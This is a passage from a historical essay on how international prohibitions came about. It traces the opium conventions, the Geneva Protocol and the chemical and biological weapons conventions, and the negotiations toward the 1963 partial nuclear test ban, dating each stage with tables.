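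The rules on entry into force did more damage than the loose wording. According to the treaty papers in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *The International Opium Convention, 1912, and Subsequent Relative Papers* (1921), the Dutch government was to invite thirty-four more states to sign. Ratification would begin once all of them had signed, and the convention would take effect three months after the last signatory ratified. These rules made commercial sense, because a country that controlled its morphine factories would lose business to any neighbour that did not. But they also let any one of forty-six governments delay the convention for all the others.

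Many states were reluctant to join the convention. Switzerland, which had a drug industry, replied that its cooperation would be almost worthless. Austria-Hungary, Norway and Sweden cited difficulties with their legislation. A second conference in July 1913 tried to persuade the holdouts. A third, in June 1914, dropped the requirement for unanimity and let states that had ratified bring the convention into force among themselves. The third conference closed three days before the assassination at Sarajevo. Sixteen states had ratified by the end of 1914, but only the United States, China and the Netherlands brought the convention into force in February 1915, followed by Honduras and Norway later that year. Britain had ratified but did not bring it into force, and Germany, France and Japan had not ratified.

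### The clause in the peace treaties

The victors of the First World War solved the problem in the Treaty of Versailles. Article 295, reprinted in the US State Department's *Section II.—Treaties (Art. 282 à 295)*, committed every party that had not yet ratified the opium convention to put it into force and pass the necessary laws within twelve months. Ratifying the peace treaty would count as ratifying the convention, so a government could not accept the peace without also accepting narcotics control. This was an early case of attaching a ban to an agreement that states needed for other reasons.

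The clause brought in thirty-four more ratifications, and by May 1921 the convention bound thirty-eight governments. The clause left a gap for Britain, which had ratified the convention without signing the protocol that activated it, because it dealt only with states that had not ratified. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 05 December 1919 vol 122 c792W* (1919), a minister assured the House of Commons in December 1919 that ratifying the peace covered both steps. The treaty with Turkey contained the same clause but never came into force, so Turkey, one of the main opium exporters, stayed outside the convention.

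For most states, the convention's entry into force is better dated to January 1920, when the Treaty of Versailles took effect, because the treaty's clause on the convention operated through ratification. Reference works usually give June 1919, when the powers signed the treaty.

### What the League of Nations added

The new League of Nations took over supervision from the Dutch government. It set up an Advisory Committee on opium whose members represented the governments most involved in the trade. The first Dutch member had directed the opium service in the Dutch Indies. May defends this arrangement because it kept the committee's proposals within what the indispensable governments would accept. The arrangement also gave the sellers of opium a say in how fast the rules tightened.

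The committee's main tool was the import certificate, which Britain had developed for other goods during the war. Under the Geneva convention of 1925, a Portuguese wholesaler who wanted German morphine first had to get a certificate from the Portuguese authorities. The German government authorised the export only after seeing it. Both countries then reported the trade to a new Permanent Central Board of independent experts, which could ask for explanations and recommend an embargo against a country that was accumulating too much.

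These rules took more than three years to come into force, although Britain ratified them within twelve months (His Majesty's Stationery Office, *International Convention relating to Dangerous Drugs*, 1928). They also did not limit production. The Advisory Committee found that licensed factories had exported 100 tons of opiates to unknown destinations between 1925 and 1929, when the world needed about 39 tons of opium- and cocaine-based medicines a year.

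The dates below come mainly from TNI's *The UN Drug Control*, a briefing by a research institute critical of prohibition. The conferences lasted weeks or months, and most of the delay came from ratification.

| Treaty | What it added | Signed | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague convention | Medical use as the only legitimate purpose; exchange of laws and statistics | January 1912 | February 1915 (three states), January 1920 (most) | 3 and 8 years |
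| Geneva agreement on opium smoking | State monopolies; a 15-year timetable for ending smoking | February 1925 | July 1926 | 1 year 5 months |
| Geneva convention | Import certificates, quarterly reports, the Permanent Central Board | February 1925 | September 1928 | 3 years 7 months |
| Limitation convention | Ceilings on manufacture and imports | July 1931 | July 1933 | 2 years |
| Bangkok agreement | Further controls on smoking | November 1931 | April 1937 | 5 years 5 months |
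| Illicit traffic convention | A duty to punish traffickers, preferably with prison | June 1936 | October 1939 | 3 years 4 months |
| Single Convention | One treaty in place of most of the others; limits on cultivation; broad penal duties | March 1961 | December 1964 | 3 years 8 months |

### How the estimates system worked

The limitation convention of 1931 closed the gap in production by requiring every government to estimate in advance how much of each drug it would need. Governments had to send their estimates for the following year to the Permanent Central Board by 1 August (US State Department, *Treaty Series No. 863*).

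Suppose a country with its own factories estimates that it needs 300 kg of morphine for hospitals and pharmacies, 500 kg to turn into codeine, and 50 kg to add to its reserves, for a total of 850 kg. During the year, foreign buyers with valid import certificates order 200 kg, which raises the amount its factories may make to 1,050 kg. The country also imports 30 kg, and its police seize 20 kg that the government passes to hospitals. Both amounts come off the limit, leaving 1,000 kg. If the factories make 1,080 kg, the extra 80 kg comes off the next year's limit.

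For example, a country that makes no morphine and estimates its needs at 40 kg may import only 40 kg. If the Board adds up the trade returns and finds that exporters have shipped 45 kg, it notifies every party, and the parties must refuse new exports to that country until the end of the year. Exports can resume sooner if the country files a supplementary estimate with an explanation, and exporters can make exceptions for the treatment of the sick.

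The rules also affected countries that had not joined. The Supervisory Body, a panel of four experts, drew up estimates for governments that sent none. An exporter had to check with the Board before sending 5 kg or more to a territory that neither the 1925 nor the 1931 convention covered. May points out that this worked because only a few countries made the drugs and everyone else needed them.

The experts could question a government's estimate but could change it only with that government's consent. The convention did not restrict the growing of opium poppies or coca, and Japan obtained an exemption for stocks of crude morphine from the colonial government's opium factory in Formosa.

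The convention still came into force faster than any other worldwide narcotics treaty in the table. It required twenty-five ratifications, including any four of eight named countries important to the trade, so no single state could block it. The League's Council could call the governments to a new conference if the convention was not in force by 13 July 1933. It took effect in July 1933, and its ceilings could apply from January 1934.

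### Who slowed the rules, and how Washington pushed

Manufacturing interests weakened the 1931 convention before governments signed it. The original draft divided production among countries by quota, and China had earlier proposed a single League factory with a world monopoly. May records strong resistance to both ideas. In 1925, colonial governments had won fifteen years to phase out opium smoking, yet Buxton lists state monopolies still operating in 1939 in nine territories, including Burma, Hong Kong, French Indo-China and the Netherlands Indies.

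The United States never joined the League but influenced its drug policy throughout. The League invited American cooperation from the start, and in 1921 the widow of Hamilton Wright, who had led the American delegation at Shanghai, sat with the Advisory Committee as an assessor. In 1925 the Americans and the Chinese walked out of the Geneva negotiations because they thought the measures too weak, according to IDPC's *The UN Drug Control Conventions* (2015). The United States signed the 1931 convention, with a reservation allowing it to apply stricter rules at home, but refused to sign the 1936 one. It also made direct policing agreements with twenty-two countries.

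American influence plausibly arose because European governments wanted the United States involved in a system that worked poorly without it, and because its ability to walk out with little to lose gave it a strong bargaining position. Buxton attributes this influence largely to European fears that the United States would leave the League, which she mistakenly says it joined in 1924.

The Americans made their largest gain during the Second World War. While Japan occupied the European colonies in Asia, the State Department asked Britain, France and the Netherlands to end opium smoking there. All three promised to do so once the colonies were liberated, and Portugal abolished it by decree in 1946. May reports good results in several territories but little progress where governments had lost control.

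### Legal supply and illicit supply

By the early 1930s the controls on licensed factories seemed to be working. In 1933 the Advisory Committee reported that the sources of supply in Western Europe were "rapidly drying up". May, who was not a neutral witness because he had served on the Permanent Central Board, credits the Supervisory Body with bringing manufacture down to roughly what medicine and science required. But legal heroin production had already fallen from 20,000 pounds in 1926 to 2,200 in 1931, before the estimates system existed, so the 1925 convention, national laws and bad publicity must have caused much of the decline.

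Other figures are less convincing. Buxton gives world opium production as 41,624 tons in 1907 and 16,653 in 1934 and calls this a fall of 82%, but the fall between those figures is 60%. Most of the 1907 crop was Chinese, and Britain and China agreed that year to a ten-year reduction, before any multilateral treaty. A reported 65% drop in opium sales across South-East Asia may partly reflect smokers moving from the monopolies' shops to smugglers.

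Nobody has claimed comparable success against the illicit trade. By 1950 only fifteen countries had ratified the treaty on punishing traffickers. May's list of what was still missing that year included a total ban on opium smoking and limits on raw opium and coca. UN officials were already drafting a single treaty to fill these gaps, and governments adopted the Single Convention in 1961. The amended text, *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs 1961* (2018), keeps the import certificates of 1925 and requires states to make unauthorised cultivation, manufacture, trade and possession punishable offences. States could still reserve the right to take up to fifteen years to end the quasi-medical use of opium and twenty-five to end the chewing of coca leaf, and to let opium smokers registered by January 1964 continue.

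By 2005, 180 states had joined. Buxton nevertheless concludes that the system is poorly suited to such a fast-changing trade, and she regards prohibition as a utopian aim. She is arguing for reform, but the survival of a large illegal market is hard to dispute. Enforcement has only ever worked on companies that hold licences.

May compared narcotics with atomic energy and argued that drug control is useful even if it only corrects violations after they happen. Atomic energy control, in May's view, would be of little value unless it prevented the most dangerous violations, which would require close and continuous inspection by international officers.

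### The five dates

| Date | Narcotics |
|---|---|
| Start of the campaign | 1874: reformers in Britain found the Anti-Opium Society |
| Trigger | 1909: the United States brings the powers together at Shanghai |
| First binding text | 1912: the Hague convention |
| Entry into force | 1915 for three states, 1920 for most |
| Working enforcement | About 1933–34 for licensed factories in Western Europe; not yet for the illicit trade |

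The 1874 date has the same weakness as the 1787 date for the slave trade, because the campaigners were mainly attacking their own country's trade. The date of the first binding text is more disputed. IDPC describes the early treaties as trade regulation because they did not require states to criminalise drugs or users, and *Regime change*, an article on the Single Convention, questions the habit of treating drug control as a smooth progression from the 1900s to the present. If only a treaty with a broad duty to punish counts, the first text dates from 1936 or 1961. The Hague convention is the better choice here because it already banned trade in prepared opium, though with an escape clause, and limited morphine and cocaine to legitimate use.

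The licensed factories came under control about sixty years after the campaign began and about twenty-five years after the trigger, so all six answers to the test are "no" even with this most generous endpoint. If the endpoint is control of the illicit trade, it has still not been reached 117 years after the Shanghai commission. The quickest step was the limitation convention, which took two and a half years to go from signature to binding ceilings. By then the Board, the import certificates and the habit of reporting already existed.

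## Chemical and biological weapons, 1899 to 1997

A conference at The Hague produced the first international ban on poison gas in 1899, thirteen years before governments signed the opium convention there. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had called the powers together to limit armaments. They agreed on no limits, but between May and July they wrote down the customs of war and adopted three declarations on new weapons. In one, the signatories promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases".

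No army had such a projectile. Price and Tannenwald conclude in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered. According to Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the American naval delegate objected that gas might decide a future war without causing needless suffering. The United States refused to sign, and Britain then refused too because the declaration lacked consensus. The declaration bound its signatories only in wars among themselves, and Rutherford (1999) notes in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* that it had no provisions for verification.

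In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. Kenyon points out in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* that this did not technically breach the declaration, because no projectile was involved. All sides soon ignored the declaration and fired gas from mortars and artillery. Gas caused more than a million casualties during the war, up to 100,000 of them fatal.

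### Six weeks in Geneva

The victors forbade Germany to make or import gas, but kept their own programmes. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts concluded that nobody could regulate the production of war gases because most toxic compounds had industrial uses. It recommended allowing gas against military targets and forbidding it only against cities. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, overrode the experts and obtained a complete ban on using gas. Five powers signed the treaty in February 1922. It never took effect because France, whose ratification it needed, objected to its rules on submarines.

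The subject came up again almost by accident in May 1925, at a League of Nations conference in Geneva on the arms trade. On the second day, the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed restricting the trade in poison gas. Zanders reconstructs the debate from the League's archives. The legal committee could not agree on whether international law already prohibited gas warfare. The military committee thought an export ban almost worthless unless states also gave up using gas, since countries with a chemical industry could make their own while the rest could not buy any to retaliate with. Delegates also could not separate war gases from industrial ones, because the compounds were the same.

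On 27 May the committee recommended leaving the matter to a special conference. Switzerland complained that this would delay progress, and the delegates eventually decided not to wait. They took the clause on gas from the failed Washington treaty and put it in a separate protocol open to all states. On 8 June General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland, which feared that Soviet Russia was developing germ weapons, persuaded the delegates to also cover bacteriological warfare. They signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June, six weeks after Burton's announcement.

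They could work this fast because most of the text was three years old and they had set aside the hard problems. The Protocol bans only the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, so states could go on developing, making and stockpiling them. It is also a contract, in which the parties agree to be bound "as between themselves". A state attacked with gas could reply with gas, and no party owed anything to a non-party, a colony or an insurgent group. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others spelled this out in reservations, which helped turn the text into a no-first-use agreement, according to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*.

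The Protocol, unlike the 1912 opium convention, bound each state from the day it deposited its ratification, so no government could delay the others. It came into general force on 8 February 1928.

The United States, which had started the process, took almost fifty years to ratify the Protocol. FAS's *Geneva Protocol*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, describes strong lobbying against the text after a Senate committee endorsed it in 1926. The Senate did not vote on it, and President Truman later withdrew it. President Nixon resubmitted it in 1970, but senators disagreed with his administration over whether it covered tear gas and herbicides, which American forces had used in Vietnam. The Ford administration avoided this dispute by renouncing most military uses of both as a matter of national policy. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously in December 1974, and Ford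 ratified it the next month.

### Why armies mostly held back

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China from 1937. The other armies of the Second World War had very large stocks but hardly used them. Kenyon thinks the main reason was fear of retaliation, especially against unprotected civilians. He adds that gas was poorly suited to fast armoured warfare and that both Roosevelt and Hitler disliked the idea of using it first.

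Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a book on the chemical weapons taboo, finds this explanation incomplete. Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of retaliation should have prevented gas attacks when it did not prevent the firebombing of cities, which was at least as terrible. They argue that governments already treated gas as a special kind of weapon. Legal and moral opposition had kept armies from making it part of ordinary planning and training, so in 1939 they were unprepared to use it.

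Their main example is American restraint in the Pacific, where gas would have been very effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels. They believe the United States faced no threat of retaliation there. This seems overstated, because Japan had been using gas in China for years and could have used it on Allied soldiers. But their question about firebombing is hard to answer by deterrence alone. The two explanations work together, because governments feared starting a gas war partly because everyone regarded it as crossing a line.

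Price and Tannenwald trace the taboo on chemical weapons to a series of accidents. Governments accepted the 1899 ban because it seemed to require no sacrifice. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the armies' gas departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, and the alarm helped the campaign for a ban. The delegates in Washington then agreed to Hughes's clause because they thought it restated older rules and was unimportant, since states could still prepare for gas warfare. Each ban made the next one look like settled law, even though nobody had enforced any of them.

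The change shows in how people defended gas. During the Senate debate on the Protocol, David Reed argued that blinding an enemy for an hour was kinder than blowing him up. Iraq gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s but did not admit it until the last year of the war, and even then it claimed to support the general rule against gas. According to BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price thinks a weak prohibition around 1900 had become a firm one by 2000, mostly because people never got used to seeing civilians choke on gas.

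The taboo protected some people much better than others. Early bans applied among "civilised" states, and Italy defended its conduct in Ethiopia by claiming that the Ethiopians did not deserve that status. Without enforcement, the norm restrained powers that valued their standing with one another and had reason to fear retaliation in kind, but it did little to protect people who could not retaliate.

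### Splitting off biological weapons

After 1945, disarmament talks dealt mainly with nuclear weapons. Concern about chemical and biological weapons revived in the 1960s, partly because the United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, a chronology from the Indian authority that implements the chemical weapons ban, records that Sweden got both kinds of weapon onto the agenda of the Geneva disarmament conference in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the conference, so this meant both were willing to talk. That year Britain proposed that the conference deal with chemical and biological weapons separately, and in 1969 it submitted a draft ban on biological weapons.

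On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological warfare without waiting for a treaty, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. Kenyon considers this one of two reasons the biological talks went quickly. The other was a belief, since abandoned, that a biological ban did not need elaborate verification. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and it came into force on 26 March 1975.

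Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention left the ban on use to the Geneva Protocol but avoided the protocol's main legal weakness. According to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), each state commits itself separately, so it remains bound even if another party breaks the convention.

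The Soviet Union violated the convention from the start. It signed and ratified the treaty, and Moscow was one of the three capitals that received other countries' ratifications, but the government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the signing.

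The convention was concluded quickly at the expense of inspections, so the other parties had no inspectors to send to Sverdlovsk. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records Ford's statement in 1975 that the United States had destroyed all its biological weapons and turned the facilities to peaceful work. The treaty therefore left the United States without biological weapons while doing nothing to stop the Soviet program.

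More patient negotiators probably would not have got a better treaty in 1972. The Soviet Union and its allies rejected all on-site inspection until 1987, so the likely alternative was no treaty for at least fifteen years. The convention also had some use. Zanders finds that no party to the Geneva Protocol has broken its ban on using biological weapons, so the ban on use has held better than the ban on possession. Several states regretted the gaps in the convention as soon as the talks closed in September 1971, according to The Trench's *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group*. A long attempt to add inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

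### Twenty years of talks about gas

The biological convention obliged its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons "in good faith". Between 1972 and 1978 the Geneva conference received about sixty working papers on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union and its allies proposed adapting the biological text, which would have meant another ban without inspectors. Western governments insisted on inspections, the Eastern states refused them, and the neutral and non-aligned states suggested relying on declarations. Far more was at stake than with biological weapons, since by the end of the Cold War the Soviet Union held 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States 29,000, according to the official figures that Kenyon cites.

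The two superpowers also negotiated privately from 1974 to 1980. They never produced the joint draft they had promised, but Kenyon credits them with settling many elements of the final treaty, including declarations of stocks, a ten-year period for destruction, controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons and a permanent secretariat. They also agreed on inspections at another party's request, though only voluntary ones. Negotiators therefore already had much of a treaty when the politics changed.

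### What changed after 1984

Iraq began using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in 1983, and in March 1984 the UN Secretary-General published a report confirming chemical attacks in the war. In April, US Vice President George Bush brought a complete draft treaty to Geneva that included mandatory short-notice inspections. The conference authorized its committee to negotiate a text. According to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, the ban had languished until then.

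The draft favored the United States because it limited short-notice inspections to sites that governments owned or controlled, which would have covered all Soviet chemical plants but few American ones. The Soviet Union did not accept intrusive inspection for another three years, and Iraq kept using gas throughout. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, and photographs of the attack strengthened public support for a ban.

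In August 1987, as relations with Washington improved, the Soviet Union announced that it would accept the American proposals on inspection and even extend them. This removed the main obstacle of the previous fifteen years. In 1989 Bush, by then president, told the UN General Assembly that he no longer required total verifiability, only "a level of verification that gives us confidence to go forward". In 1990 the two countries agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by 2002. The agreement never came into force, but it showed other governments that the two largest possessors were serious.

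The chemical industry also took part in the negotiations from 1986, and governments ran trial inspections at industrial and military sites from late 1988. The treaty would have to open private factories to foreign inspectors, so companies could probably have blocked it in several national parliaments. In the 1920s the same industry had talked up gas warfare to win tariffs.

The United States removed a further obstacle by giving up, by 1992, its demands to keep the right to retaliate with gas and to hold a reserve stockpile. Bush also obtained a one-year deadline for finishing the talks. Some Arab states still wanted to link chemical disarmament to nuclear disarmament, which in practice meant Israel's arsenal. Many developing countries mainly wanted to buy chemicals without restriction. The Australia Group, industrialised countries that coordinated their export controls on such chemicals,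 promised to review those controls, and NACWC regards this promise as probably the key to broad support. The conference's chairman on chemical weapons, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, drafted compromises on the remaining points, and the conference adopted the text on 3 September 1992.

Of these causes, the Soviet reversal looks the most important. Iraq's attacks led to a mandate in 1984 but no agreement on inspection, and American policy and industry support would have achieved little if Soviet plants had stayed closed to inspectors. *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (Walker 2022), a retrospective by a former British arms control official, partly credits the end of the Cold War. Iraq's attacks probably affected when the treaty was reached more than whether it was reached, because they made governments want a treaty just when one became possible.

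Walker counts twenty years of talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, starting from the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention. *Chemical Weapons*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), gives twelve years, which matches a count from the creation of a working group in 1980. Counting from the Swedish initiative of 1968 gives twenty-four years.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

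The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 governments signed it within two days. It was to take effect 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification, which came from Hungary in late 1996. In the four years between signature and entry into force on 29 April 1997, a preparatory commission wrote inspection procedures, trained inspectors and set up a laboratory. This allowed the convention's permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to start work at once.

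The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, which solves a problem the delegates of 1925 could not. Under this rule, the general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and quantities that fit that use. A factory may make phosgene for plastics, but it breaks the convention if it fills shells with the gas or makes far more than its customers could need. The rule also covers poisons not yet invented. Zanders traces it to work by League committees after 1925, and an early version appeared in a British draft treaty of 1933.

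The convention also lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what inspectors check but do not limit the ban. Each state declares its weapons, its weapons plants and the civilian plants that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors check the sites against the declarations and watch the weapons being destroyed. If one government suspects another of hiding something, it can request a short-notice challenge inspection. No government requested one in the convention's first twenty-five years, so nobody knows how well such an inspection would work against a state determined to resist.

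Destroying the declared stockpiles was planned to take ten years but took more than twenty-six from the date the convention came into force. The United States was the last declared possessor to finish, destroying its final munitions in July 2023.

### Syria, 2013 to 2014

Syria joined the Geneva Protocol in 1968 but stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention and built up a chemical stockpile. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held Damascus suburbs. President Obama, who had earlier called chemical weapons a red line, threatened air strikes. Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line* that the attack moved the United States to act when more than 100,000 deaths in the war had not.

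On 14 September, twenty-four days after the attack, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove the weapons, and Syria deposited its accession to the convention. The convention became binding on Syria a month later. The last of Syria's declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, ten months after the attack.

This was extremely fast, but Syria was joining a system that already existed. The treaty was twenty years old and the inspectorate had been working for sixteen, so nobody had to negotiate definitions or train inspectors during the crisis. The threat of force gave the Syrian government a reason to accept, and the government could not easily refuse Russia, its main protector. Notte, who studies Russian–American cooperation in the Middle East, describes the removal as a joint effort by the two powers. As in Brazil in 1850, the threat of force worked partly because a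 treaty was already in place.

Syria's attacks did not end when it joined the convention. Zanders dates its use of nerve agents and chlorine against its own population to 2013–2018, so the attacks continued well after the last declared chemicals had gone. Chlorine was easy to keep or replace because it is a common industrial chemical. In 2018 the convention's members had the OPCW set up a team to identify those responsible, since its earlier investigators could establish only that an attack had taken place. The team found the Syrian government culpable in several cases, and the members restricted Syria's rights in the organisation. Walker accuses Russia of defending Syria at all costs and undermining the OPCW's work.

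In October 2013, Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the episode had strengthened the taboo, because both sides in the war denied using gas and Syria then joined the convention. The later attacks weaken this argument. Denial shows that a government knows the rule and wants to appear to follow it, but Syria denied its attacks while continuing them.

### The five dates

| Date | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
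|---|---|---|
| Start of the campaign | 1899: the Hague conference | 1925: Poland's proposal in Geneva |
| Trigger | 1984: the UN confirms gas attacks in the Iran–Iraq war, and the Geneva conference begins drafting a treaty | 1969: the United States renounces biological weapons |
| First binding text | 1925 for use, 1993 for the weapons themselves | 1925 for use, 1972 for the weapons themselves |
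| Entry into force | 1928 and 1997 | 1928 and 1975 |
| Working enforcement | From 1997 for declared stocks and civilian industry; not yet for states that hide weapons | Not yet |

The 1899 declaration could count as an even earlier binding text for chemical weapons, but it covered only projectiles, and armies ignored it in the First World War. That war is also a possible trigger, although governments took almost seven years after it to agree on a ban on use alone, and another half-century to negotiate seriously about the weapons themselves.

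The chemical ban took 98 years from the start of the campaign to 1997, and 13 years from the trigger, so all six answers are "no", even with a generous endpoint that treats the arrival of inspectors as working enforcement. Moving the trigger to August 1987, when the Soviet Union accepted inspections, changes one answer, because the convention came into force nine years and eight months later, just inside the ten-year limit. The biological ban gets six "no" answers whichever trigger is used, because its convention still has no inspectors more than fifty years after governments signed it.

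## The 1963 nuclear test ban and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Soviet refusal to admit foreign inspectors, which held up the chemical weapons talks until 1987, had already blocked a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the need for inspectors by banning only nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It allows underground explosions, which other countries often could not detect. Negotiators settled the text in ten days, after eight years of talks about a wider ban.

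### Fallout and the first proposals

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, when its designers had expected 8 million. Fallout sickened nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. One crew member died. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test also fell on Japan. Weeks after the Bikini test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, publicly called for a halt to testing.

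Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, count 231 American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. The share of Americans who supported a ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957, and the chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures in support from more than 9,000 scientists.

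The Soviet Union proposed a test ban in May 1955, as part of a plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese regard both sides' proposals in these years mainly as propaganda (*Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Arms Control Association, 2003). Western governments refused until 1959 to agree to a test ban without progress on other kinds of disarmament.

This stemmed from a technical disagreement about whether nuclear tests could be detected from abroad. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that a ban needed no inspectors because other countries would record any explosion. President Eisenhower replied that other countries could be sure of detecting only the largest explosions.

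### The experts and the moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did too. This embarrassed Eisenhower, who had complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He proposed that scientists first work out how to police a ban.

Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August. They recommended 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, which they expected to detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of roughly 15 kilotons. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors.

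The three nuclear powers opened negotiations on 31 October 1958 and stopped testing within days. The moratorium rested on public promises, with no treaty or inspectors, and lasted almost three years. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

The talks soon ran into trouble when the Americans announced in January 1959 that new data from their underground tests showed explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet delegation objected, with good reason. Burr and Montford explain that the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, and its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

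Even so, by spring 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests and suspend those temporarily. Eisenhower and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of agreement disappeared.

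The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, a record. American scientists who studied the Soviet series concluded that Soviet laboratories had been working at full capacity throughout the moratorium.

### Three inspections or seven

An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, but an underground explosion mostly shakes the ground, much as a small earthquake does. Monitoring posts would record many tremors that nobody could identify from a distance, so Western governments wanted the right to send inspectors. The Soviet Union first demanded a veto over inspections and then offered a small annual quota, which narrowed the dispute to the size of the quota.

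| Date | American and British position (inspections a year) | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | About 20 | Three |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | Two or three |
| Early 1963 | Seven, with Kennedy willing to consider six or five | Two or three |
| July 1963 | No quota pursued | None |

The figure of 20 came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year. Suppose the Soviet Union hid ten tests among those hundred, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they reached one. Twenty visits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one test, seven visits 53%, and three visits 27%.

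If, correcting for the Air Force's mistake, there were only fifty unidentified tremors, again including ten tests, three visits would have had a 50% chance of catching at least one test. The Soviet offer would then have given the Americans almost as much security as they expected from seven visits. Inspectors would also have done better than chance by choosing the most suspicious sites, though some American scientists doubted that a visit would always show whether a tremor had been a test.

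Inspections mattered to both sides for reasons beyond detecting tests. Eisenhower saw them partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union relatively weak. His complaint that inspection meant spying was therefore at least partly sincere, and better seismometers alone would not have removed it.

### From the missile crisis to Moscow

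In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. In the letters that ended the crisis, President Kennedy and Khrushchev both mentioned the need for arms control. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that a test ban was a far simpler problem than Cuba had been, and he accepted inspections in principle.

Khrushchev also believed that the Americans had already lowered their demand to between two and four inspections a year. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had discussed numbers informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, but the Soviet side continued to cite the lower figure. By April, the Western governments were offering to spread about thirty inspections over seven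 years, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from the time in Papers Past. This was a little over four a year, while Khrushchev was already hinting that he might withdraw his offer of two or three.

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow. In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced the talks, called for an easing of the Cold War and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev praised the speech as the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he proposed a ban that left out underground tests.

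The talks opened on 15 July. Khrushchev refused to allow even the two or three inspections he had offered earlier, and compared American assurances that inspectors would not spy to a cat promising to eat the mice but leave the bacon. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, stopped pressing for a full ban the same day.

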